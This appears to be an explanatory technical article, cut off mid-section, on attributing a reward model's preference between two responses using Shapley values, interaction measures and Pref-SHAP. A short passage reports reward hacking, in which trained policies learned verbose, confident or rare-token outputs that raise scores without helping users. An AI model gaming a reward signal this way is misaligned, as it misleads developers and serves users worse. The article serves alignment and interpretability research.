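# Explaining why a reward model prefers one response to another: attribution and feature interactions across the pair

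## Reward models, preferences and feature interactions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. AI developers train reward models on human or AI preferences, and use them to judge qualities nobody can write a formula for, such as the clarity of an explanation. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to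 pick the best of several candidate responses and to filter training data.

Explaining why a reward model scores one response above another means dividing the difference in score among features of the two responses. A feature is any part or property that can be credited with some of that difference. It can be a token (a word or piece of a word), a sentence, an attribute such as length, or a pattern of activity inside the model. Features often act together rather than each adding a fixed amount to the score, which complicates the division. With two responses, it is also not obvious which combinations of features can matter.

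### From comparisons to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response an annotator chose and the response they rejected. The annotator saw both responses side by side, but the reward model usually processes them one at a time. In the default design that Lambert describes, a language model processes the prompt and one response y, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the last token into the score, r(x, y). Such a model is separable, meaning that it scores each response without using the other as input. Joint reward models, such as a language model prompted to compare two answers, process both responses together.

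The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with choices. It sets the probability of preferring response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts the margin, A's score minus B's score, into the probability that A wins. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Swapping the responses reverses the margin's sign, a property known as antisymmetry, so a margin of 1 becomes −1 and the probability becomes 27%. The margin is also the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so an explanation of the margin is an explanation of the log-odds.

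Training minimizes the average over all examples of the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones, but the loss contains no information about why the annotator preferred them.

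The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, suits the ranking of sports teams from match results. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to apply it to annotators' choices between responses. The assumptions are that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the response with the higher total, and that the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model, which has a slightly different formula.

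Sun and colleagues also point to a shortage of data. A public arena that ranked 130 language models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score separately. The reward model has to generalize from features that responses share, so any feature common among chosen responses can acquire weight, whether or not it was the reason for the choice. A feature is a spurious driver if it changes the model's preference without making the response better.

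Only differences between scores have meaning for a preference. Suppose that someone adds a constant c(x), which may depend on the prompt, to the score of every response to that prompt. The margin becomes

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

and the probability and the loss stay as they were. Training thus leaves the constant undetermined, and a score of 7 is neither high nor low until there is another response to the same prompt to set beside it.

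The constant does matter for decisions that pool responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. But when they kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool drawn from many prompts, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the kept responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An explanation of a single score can therefore differ from an explanation of a preference, because it may credit something in the prompt that cancels out when two responses to that prompt are compared.

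### Why anyone wants the explanation

A reward model is a stand-in for what its developers want, and training a policy against it is in effect a search for whatever raises the score. Lambert writes that during over-optimization, the score usually keeps climbing while the quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Policies have learned to write long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, and even to repeat rare tokens that happened to score well. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to combining many criteria into one number. That number still reflects easily detected traits such as verbosity and deferential formatting, which are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

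OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched. Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to favor the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the word, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably also more playful in other ways, which the signal was meant to reward. It was still enough to locate the source, and OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

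Finding one feature that drives a reward model's preferences may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how a penalty on length shortens responses as intended but shifts training pressure onto features correlated with length. To anticipate that shift, a developer needs to know which other features the reward model responds to, and which it responds to in combination.

### Attribution, baselines and the Shapley value

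An attribution divides a model's output into amounts credited to features. A running example with invented numbers will help. A prompt asks a factual question, and the responses differ in only two respects: whether the answer is correct, and whether it is long. A reward model gives these scores:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | 2 | 4 |

If response A is correct and short, and response B is wrong and long, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1 and A wins with probability 73%. If the extra words add nothing useful, length is a spurious driver that reduces A's margin from 2 to 1.

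The correct, long response scores 4. Making a wrong answer correct adds 2 points if the answer is short and 3 if it is long. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, averages each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. "Correct" therefore gets (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 points and "long" gets (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, which add up to the response's score of 4.

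For n features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S, and the first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of the following properties:

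- the credits sum to the output with all features present minus the output with none (efficiency);
- two features that add the same amount in every situation receive equal credit (symmetry);
- a feature that never changes the output receives nothing (dummy);
- the credits for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their separate credits (linearity).

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, so a baseline has to stand in for the missing feature. In the example, the baseline was a wrong, short answer. If the baseline is instead a correct, short answer, the correct, long response differs from it only in length, so "long" receives 2 points and "correct" receives none. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Each variable receives one half when the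 baseline is (0, 0), but the second variable receives the full value of 1 when the baseline is (1, 0). Both attributions are valid because they describe different comparisons. A neutral baseline would remove the ambiguity, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that one may not exist.

Choosing what should replace a missing feature is harder for text. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) replaces a missing word with a placeholder, such as a zero vector or a word outside the model's vocabulary. This can be done with any token, though the resulting text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A placeholder can't remove a property such as correctness from an answer, so someone has to write a wrong answer instead.

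When features are correlated, an attribution can depend on how one fills in the absent features. One can draw them from a reference distribution regardless of the remaining features, or from cases that resemble the response in those remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree in general only when the features are independent. Suppose that long answers in a dataset are usually correct, and that a reward model rewards correctness but ignores length. Under the second method, length still receives credit, because knowing that an answer is long raises its expected score. That credit would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the model uses length, but not one who wants to know what length predicts about the score.

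### Interactions

Attributing reward to single features loses information about how they interact. In the table, length adds 1 point to a wrong answer and 2 points to a correct one. Another reward model could add 2.5 points for correctness and 1.5 for length, regardless of the other feature. Both models would have the same Shapley values for the correct, long response, 2.5 for correctness and 1.5 for length, but the second would reward length less than the first when the answer is correct and more when it is wrong.

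The interaction between two features captures what separates these models. It is the effect of the two together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither).

This gives 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 for the table and 4 − 2.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0 for the additive model. The two models have the same Shapley values because the Shapley value splits the first model's extra point evenly between the two features. With more than two features, the result can also depend on which of the others are present, and interaction measures differ in how they average over those cases.

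When a reward model compares two responses to a prompt, features can interact in three places. A within-response interaction is between two features of the same response, such as "correct" and "long" in the table. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of negation, where "not" reverses the effect of "good", so neither word's contribution makes sense alone.

Prompt features can also interact with response features. If the prompt asks for a one-sentence answer, for example, length should lower a score that it might otherwise raise. In a separable model, prompt features can affect the margin only through such interactions, because a prompt feature that raises every response's score by the same amount adds a constant c(x), which cancels.

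A cross-response interaction is between a feature of response A and a feature of response B. For example, a judge might prefer correct answers and use length only to break ties, in favor of the longer answer. A preference function is any function of the two responses whose sign shows which one is preferred. Here it is +1 when A wins, −1 when B wins and 0 for a tie. In this example, A is always short and B is always wrong. If A is also wrong and B is short, the function is 0. Making A correct changes it to +1, and making B long instead changes it to −1. Making both changes gives +1, because the judge ignores length when only one answer is correct. The interaction between A's correctness and B's length is therefore 1 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 1.

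Yet scoring each response alone, with 2 points for correctness and 1 for length, would produce the same judge's choices. The interaction calculated from the margin between those scores is 1 − 2 − (−1) + 0 = 0. Both descriptions therefore give the same winner for every pair, but only one includes an interaction between features across the pair. Observed choices alone cannot show which description is right, so anyone who reports a cross-response interaction has to state which preference function it was calculated from.

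### Four views of what to explain

Four views compete over what an explanation of a preference should be about:

- Each response can be explained separately, because a separable reward model computes the margin by subtraction and an explainer can subtract the attributions in the same way.
- The comparison itself must be explained, with the features of both responses in a single calculation, because a preference is a relation between two responses and not a property of either.
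- Responses should be rewritten and rescored, changing one attribute and as little else as possible, because only a realistic edited response reveals what the attribute does to the score.
- Preferences should be traced to features inside the reward model, because the words and attributes that people think to test may not be the ones the model computes with.

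## The view that each response can be explained separately

The argument for explaining each response separately is that a separable reward model scores A and B independently, then subtracts to get the margin r(x, A) − r(x, B). Editing one response therefore cannot change the other's score.

### Why the margin has no cross-response interactions

Take any feature of A and any feature of B. Let A₁ be response A with its feature and A₀ the same response without it, and define B₁ and B₀ likewise. Leaving out the prompt, which stays fixed, the interaction between the two features is

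[r(A₁) − r(B₁)] − [r(A₁) − r(B₀)] − [r(A₀) − r(B₁)] + [r(A₀) − r(B₀)] = 0.

Each of the four scores appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The same holds for continuous features, such as activations inside the model. The derivative of the margin m with respect to a feature a of A is the derivative of r(A), which does not depend on any feature b of B. The mixed derivative ∂²m/∂a∂b is therefore zero.

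The proof's only assumption about r is separability, so the reward model can have billions of parameters and any number of within-response interactions. This second difference is zero whichever other features are present, so any measure that averages it over different contexts is also exactly zero. The only condition on the explainer is that removing a feature from A must leave B unchanged. Shared-feature masking, which removes a feature such as length from both responses at once, breaks this condition, as does filling the gaps in A with text chosen to match B.

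Shapley values follow the same pattern. The value function for the margin is the value function for A's score minus the one for B's score. B's features never change A's score, so their Shapley values for that score are zero, and the same holds for A's features and B's score. By linearity, a feature of A has the same Shapley value for the margin as for A's score, and a feature of B has its Shapley value for B's score with the sign reversed. An explainer can therefore compute Shapley values for each score separately and subtract B's from A's.

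If the margin is separable, each response can still be explained separately when groups of features receive credit. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) defines n-Shapley values, which give credit to every group of up to n features. Raising n changes the explanation only if the function contains interactions among more than n features. With a separable margin, "correct" and "long" may need joint credit when they describe the same response, but never when one describes A and the other describes B.

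Explainers often replace an absent feature with many sampled alternatives and average the outputs. Averaging margins preserves the separation between A and B, but averaging probabilities generally does not, even if the explainer converts the average back to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average of the log-odds is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

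Standard tools can already explain a single response's score. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of a text. The method masks different tokens, rescores the text, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which tokens are present. Each token's coefficient is its credit. Researchers have also applied both tools to a safety reward model.

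Koo and colleagues used the credits for training. They converted them into positive weights that sum to 1 and used these to spread each response's reward over its tokens, instead of giving the policy one reward at the end. Using SHAP this way raised the policy's win rate against its starting point from 48.7% to 54.0% on a helpfulness dataset, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% on the UltraFeedback dataset. These mixed results show how useful the credits are for training, not whether they describe the reward model correctly. The raw credits are also better for subtracting two explanations, because the conversion to positive weights discards their signs.

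### The objection that people care about the probability

The earlier reward model gives a response 2 points for being correct and 1 for being long, so r = 2·correct + long. Response A is correct and short, B is wrong and long, and the baseline for both is a wrong, short answer. In the margin r(A) − r(B), A's correctness gets a credit of 2, B's length gets −1, and the interaction between them is 0.

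But people rarely need the margin itself. A developer may want to know how likely an annotator is to choose A, or just which response wins. The table shows the interaction for each quantity, calculated from its values with neither feature, with one and with both. The decision equals 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and 0.5 for a tie.

| Quantity explained | Neither | A correct | B long | Both | Interaction | Credit to A's correctness | Credit to B's length |
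|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability that A wins | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.081 | 0.421 | −0.190 |
| Log of that probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −1.313 | −0.313 | 0.434 | 0.783 | −0.403 |
| Decision | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the cross-response interaction is zero only in the first row. On the probability scale, making A correct adds 38 percentage points to its chance of winning if B is short and 46 points if B is long. The relative credit changes too, with A's correctness getting twice as much credit as B's length for the margin and three times as much for the decision.

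*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley values for the log-odds, probability and decision of a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. This model is much simpler than a reward model but has the same output curve. On the log-odds scale, each feature's Shapley value depended only on that feature. For the probability and the decision, it also depended on the other feature's value and on how much both features vary. Which feature mattered most, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the output, could change with the scale. The Shapley values for the decision also jumped at the threshold, so two nearly identical cases on either side of it could get very different explanations.

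### Where the interaction comes from

Suppose that A's feature adds a to the margin, B's feature subtracts b, and g is the curve that converts the margin m into the quantity of interest. The interaction is

g(m + a − b) − g(m + a) − g(m − b) + g(m) = −∫₀ᵃ ∫₀ᵇ g″(m + s − t) dt ds.

The right-hand side contains only the curvature of g. For a straight line, g″ is zero and the interaction disappears. The logistic function has

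σ″(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)),

which is positive below 0, where the curve gets steeper, and negative above 0, where it flattens out.

In the example, the margins 0 and 1 enter with a plus sign, and −1 and 2 with a minus sign. Both pairs average 0.5, but the second is more spread out. Because the average is above 0, the flattening of the probability curve lowers the second pair's total probability to 1.150, compared with 1.231 for the first, and the difference of 0.081 is the interaction. More generally, when each feature helps its own response, the interaction has the same sign as the average of the margin with neither feature and the margin with both. If A's feature in the example were worth 1 point and B's were worth 2, that average would be −0.5 and the interaction −0.081. If the two features were worth the same, the interaction would be zero.

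The logarithm of the probability curves downward everywhere, since its second derivative is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The interaction between two features is therefore positive whenever each helps its own response. It is the same, 0.434, for the log-probability that A wins and the log-probability that B wins. These differ by the margin, whose interaction is zero. Since the interaction raises both log-probabilities equally, it can hardly be a reason for preferring one response to the other.

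The interaction on the probability scale also depends on the model's confidence. Multiplying every score in the example by 5 leaves all the rankings unchanged but raises this interaction from 0.081 to 0.487, close to the value of 0.5 for the decision. Dividing every score by 10 instead reduces it to about 0.0001.

Defenders of separate explanations can therefore reply that the interaction comes from the output curve, not from anything the model compared. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls such interactions mechanical and distinguishes them from conceptual interactions, in which one variable changes the influence of another. In his example, the probability of buying a house depends on how much the buyer likes it and how good an investment it is, and the log-odds are the sum of the two. Liking the house one unit more adds 15 percentage points to the probability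 when the investment value is −2 and 23 points when it is −1. The difference is 0.081 before rounding, exactly the interaction in the reward example, because both calculations use matching parts of the same symmetric curve.

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, held that results measured as probabilities are interesting only for what they reflect about an underlying quantity, such as memory. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale can eliminate it. Every cross-response interaction that the logistic function produces from a separable margin is removable, because converting the probabilities back to log-odds restores the separable margin.

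Crossover interactions cannot be removed by an increasing transformation, which suggests a test for separability. Suppose making A correct raised its chance of beating a short B but lowered its chance of beating a long B. No separable reward model could produce that pattern, whatever increasing function it used to convert the difference in rewards into a probability.

Some political scientists have argued that researchers who expect an interaction that comes from the logistic curve alone can test for it in a logistic regression without a product term (the two variables multiplied together). *Compression and Conditional Effects* (2015) disagrees, because leaving out the term can bias researchers toward finding an interaction. The argument also applies to reward models. A separable model has no term that combines features of A with features of B, so interactions will appear on the probability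 scale whatever the annotators did. These interactions are therefore not evidence that annotators weighed one response's features against the other's.

The margin is still not a neutral scale, because whether two effects interact depends on the scale on which they are added. In *The Problem with Interactions*, Grossmann (2025) imagines an experiment with success rates of 60% with neither treatment, 80% with only the first and 30% with only the second. If the treatments do not interact, the success rate with both is 50% when effects add on the probability scale, 40% on the log-probability scale and 53.3% on the log-odds scale. With the Gaussian curve of the Thurstone model, it is 52.5%. The reason to favor the margin is that a separable reward model computes it by subtracting one response's score from the other's. The logistic function is applied afterward, and ranking responses does not require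 it.

The zero interaction between responses is also a property of the model, not of the people who supplied the comparisons. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out that the Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions. Under the model, if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability 0.778. Real annotators' preferences may not fit this pattern, and critics of separate explanations argue that subtracting one score from another fails altogether when preferences are cyclic.

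### When the probability is still the right target

Simonsohn advises choosing the scale according to the question. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework, and we want to know whether the texts make an A more likely. Students who would have gotten an A anyway can't benefit, and a correct answer has to account for that ceiling. If the question is instead about how involved students are, and grades are only a proxy for that, the ceiling is an unwanted effect of the measure and log-odds are the better choice.

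The corresponding question for a reward model is how often annotators would choose A. If an edit makes A correct, a developer forecasting A's win rate needs to know that the gain is 46 points against a long, wrong answer and 38 against a short one. A system that sends a prompt to a human whenever the model's preference is uncertain also needs accurate probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration step before using reward scores for routing or safety checks. If calibration rescales the margins, it also changes the interaction, as multiplying the scores did above.

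Zhang and Ranganath make a more general case for starting from the probability. They prove that any evaluation of a language model that respects both the preferences and how often each prompt and response occurs must be a form of win rate, meaning an average of some increasing function of the preference probability. But that function can be the log-odds, as it is in RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model. The competing response then contributes only a constant, so developers can train the policy on r(x, A) alone. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, every increasing function leads to the same best policy, so the theorem gives no reason to explain the probability rather than the margin.

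The log-probability becomes the right target if developers train on it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the raw reward with log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward, at a standard setting of the training penalty, makes the second response about 10 times more likely relative to the first. With the transformed reward the factor is 1.01, which better reflects how little a reader would gain. Features of the reference response affect how much an improvement to y is worth, so an explanation of this training signal should include the interaction between the two responses' features.

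The decision is what matters to a developer who only wants the better of two responses, but the margin also shows how close that decision was.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Separate scoring also lets researchers examine a reward model exhaustively, at least for very short responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 language models. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete response, about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama models. Because each score doesn't depend on the other response in a pair, 256,000 scores determine the margins of nearly 33 billion pairs.

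The models differed a great deal, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's small Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while its small Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "love" 2.28, a margin of 1.08, or a 75% probability that "freedom" is preferred. But it gave "LOVE" 3.25, which reduces the margin to 0.11 and the probability to 53%, so most of its apparent preference for freedom over love was due to capitalization.

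The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and slurs. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data. The scores show that the model penalizes the word, but they can't confirm that explanation.

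The researchers compared the models with people using a website where visitors choose between two things, people or concepts taken from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and people. Ignoring ties, this means two reward models would agree on about 78% of pairs, and a reward model and the visitors on about 65%. Visitors saw pictures and were not a representative sample, which may explain some of the disagreement between models and people, but not the disagreement among models.

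The models' scores also had very different scales. Average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, which doesn't affect preferences because a model's average cancels in the margin between two responses. But the variance ranged from less than 0.001 to 12. If the scores are treated as log-odds, a response that scores one standard deviation above the other has a 97% chance of winning in the model with the widest spread and less than 51% in the one with the narrowest. Interactions on the probability scale would differ just as widely between these models, even if they ranked every token identically.

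Christian and colleagues also changed the prompt, asking for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. If each token had a fixed value and the prompt only added a constant, every margin would have stayed the same. Instead, positive words tended to score higher for "best" and negative words for "worst". This is an interaction between the prompt and the response. For a negative word N and a positive word P, it is the change in the margin between them:

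[r(worst, N) − r(worst, P)] − [r(best, N) − r(best, P)].

Subtracting one response's score from the other's does not remove it, because it is already inside each score.

However, the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of those for "best". Many tokens scored badly for both prompts, and a few scored well for both, including "depends" and "sonder" (the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own). In nine of the ten models, scores for "best" distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. Scores for "worst" showed the opposite pattern in only five models, so the evidence for this part of the framing effect is weaker.

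A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to 54 prompts, half positive and half negative. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about love and friendship higher. The differences reversed for negative prompts. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but closing most of it took around 100,000 or more comparisons. Part of the credit for "freedom" can therefore come from the underlying language model rather than from annotators' choices.

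Word frequency also affected scores. For "best", more common words scored higher in all ten models, but the effect remained statistically significant in only two after the 2025 study controlled for how positive the words were. For "worst", it remained significant in eight. Frequency seems to be a spurious influence, since a word isn't a better answer just because it is common.

One-token responses can't reveal interactions between words. The 2025 study therefore also searched for longer high-scoring responses, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, but "LOVE" between the asterisks that mark bold text scored 9.05. The asterisks may add about 4.5 points to any word's score, or they may interact with this one. Distinguishing the two would take two more scores from the same model, one for the asterisks alone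 and one for an empty response.

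## The view that the comparison itself must be explained

Pref-SHAP is the most developed method for explaining a comparison directly instead of explaining two separate scores. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*. They designed it for items with a fixed list of features, such as tennis players described by height, weight and year of birth, and did not test it on a language reward model.

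### A preference function instead of two scores

Pref-SHAP explains a preference function g(A, B), where the probability that A wins is σ(g(A, B)). Antisymmetry, g(B, A) = −g(A, B), ensures that the two items' chances of winning add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case g(A, B) = r(A) − r(B).

Unlike separate scores, the general function can represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. With separate scores, the margins r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) also sets out the converse, that if the strengths of preference add up to zero around every cycle, some set of scores reproduces them. A general preference function can give each of the 45 pairs among ten responses its own strength, while ten scores determine only nine independent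 margins. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) applies a function of this kind to language models.

Hu and colleagues learn g with a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two items are. To compare a new pair (A, B) with a pair (C, D) from the training data, they calculate

k(A, C) k(B, D) − k(A, D) k(B, C).

The first product is large when the new pair resembles the old one in the same order, and the second is large when it resembles the old one in reverse order. Their difference changes sign when A and B swap places, so g is antisymmetric. With a suitable k, this method can approximate any bounded, continuous, antisymmetric function as closely as desired.

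### Hiding a feature in both items at once

Pref-SHAP gives one credit to each named feature of the comparison, in four steps:

1. Choose a set S of features to keep, such as height and weight.
2. Keep those features in both items and replace all the others with values drawn from the data. For each item, draw values that are typical of items with the same kept features.
3. Average g over many such draws. The average is the value v(S).
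4. Repeat for other sets and combine the values with the Shapley formula.

In symbols, the value function is

v(S) = E[ g( (A_S, X), (B_S, X′) ) ],

where A_S and B_S are the kept features and X and X′ are the replacements. When S is empty, both items are random draws from the same population, so v is zero by antisymmetry and the credits add up to g(A, B). Swapping the two items reverses the sign of every credit.

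One example is the judge who prefers correct answers and breaks ties in favor of the longer answer. Response A is correct and short, and B is wrong and long. Removed features take their values from a wrong, short answer. Keeping only correctness gives +1, keeping only length gives −1, and keeping both gives +1. So correctness gets (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 and length gets (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.5, which add up to the preference of 1.

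An alternative is to join the two items into one list and compute a Shapley value for each entry, so that d features per item yield 2d credits. Hu and colleagues reject this because it squares the number of feature sets, from 1,024 to more than a million when d is 10, and because it can give the same feature different credits depending on which item comes first. In one of their experiments, the order was arbitrary, yet the average credit for one feature differed greatly between the left-hand and right-hand items.

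The amount of computation is a real problem for a general preference function. It is much smaller for a separable reward model, because an explainer can mask each response separately and needs only 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 feature sets. The inconsistency objection is weaker. If g is exactly antisymmetric and the replacements come from the same distribution for both items, swapping the items only reverses the sign of each credit. The discrepancy in the experiment must have had another source, such as estimation error.

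Shared-feature masking also loses information. Suppose the same judge compares two wrong, long answers. Hiding length from both changes nothing, so length gets no credit. With separate masks, A's length gets +1 and B's gets −1, which shows that the judge responds to length and that the two effects cancel. Shared-feature masking also can't reveal an interaction between A's length and B's length, since it never changes one without the other. The credit a feature gets when it is hidden in only one response has a clear enough meaning, because a developer can shorten A and leave B alone, although Hu and colleagues consider credit hard to interpret when a feature is hidden in only one item.

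### Experiments on battles, contests and matches

Hu and colleagues compared Pref-SHAP on a general preference model with ordinary SHAP on what they call a utility model, a separable model that gives each item a score. The table shows how well the two models predicted held-out results. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of winning to an item that won than to one that lost, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rankability runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a single ranking fits the results better.

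| Data | Comparisons | Items | AUC, general model | AUC, utility model | Rankability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic matches | 40,000 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Chameleon contests | 106 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Pokémon battles | 60,000 | 800 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Tennis matches | 95,359 | 3,483 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Clicks on a fashion website | 85,144 | 20,626 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

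The synthetic data provide the clearest test because the researchers knew the right answer. They gave each item four random numbers and assigned it to one of three clusters. One number determined the winner of matches within a cluster, and each of the others determined the winner between a particular pair of clusters, with the higher number winning. Pref-SHAP gave the most credit to the within-cluster number, which determines a third of random matches, and roughly equal credit to the other three, which determine two-ninths each. For matches between two particular clusters, Pref-SHAP identified the number that determined the winner, but the explanation of the utility model did not.

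Pokémon are game characters with types such as fire and water, and some types have an advantage over others. Pref-SHAP assigned importance to both type and speed, while the explanation of the utility model assigned it only to type. In matches among four types, where only fire and water had an advantage or disadvantage against each other, Pref-SHAP identified those two as the most important, but the explanation of the utility model did not.

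The chameleon data record fights between male dwarf chameleons. An earlier study had fitted a Bradley-Terry model and found that a taller casque (the crest on the head) and a larger flank patch helped most. The utility model's explanation matched this result. Pref-SHAP also found, in each of six subsets of the data, that having a larger jaw than the opponent reduced a chameleon's chances. But there is no independent evidence that the jaw effect is real, and each test of accuracy used only a tenth of the 106 contests, or about 11.

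The advantage was small on the other datasets and nearly vanished on the website data, which a single ranking fitted best. On the tennis and website data, the general model also used information about the context, such as whether a tennis court was indoors, so its slightly higher accuracy may not come from dropping the assumption of separate scores.

### What changes for a separable reward model

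For a separable model, Pref-SHAP's value function splits in two:

v(S) = E[ r(A_S, X) ] − E[ r(B_S, X′) ].

Each term involves only one response, because the replacements for a response's features depend only on that response's kept features. The same is true if the replacements come from a fixed baseline. Either way, Pref-SHAP gives exactly the same result as explaining each response separately and subtracting.

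Hu and colleagues recognize this, and they used subtraction to explain their utility models. Their experiments therefore compare two models, not two ways of explaining the same model, and the gains came from explaining a richer model. In the synthetic data, a different number decides each kind of match. The utility model could not represent that rule, so no accurate explanation of the model could have revealed it.

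A developer could train a general preference model on the same comparisons as the reward model and apply Pref-SHAP to the general model. This might reveal patterns in the annotators' choices that the reward model did not capture, but it would not explain the reward model, which is used to train the policy.

Even for a general model, part of the method may not transfer to language. Hu and colleagues estimate the averages with a technique adapted from RKHS-SHAP, an earlier method that works only for kernel models. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) reports that RKHS-SHAP became less accurate as the function it explained became more complex. With a language model, an explainer would have to estimate the same averages by running the model on many altered pairs.

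### Following a path from one response to the other

Cheng takes a different route to explaining the comparison, starting from Integrated Gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from a baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Cheng's version, Pairwise Integrated Gradients, starts at response B and ends at response A. If a and b are lists of numbers describing the two responses, feature f gets the credit

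(a_f − b_f) × ∫₀¹ (∂r/∂x_f)(b + t(a − b)) dt.

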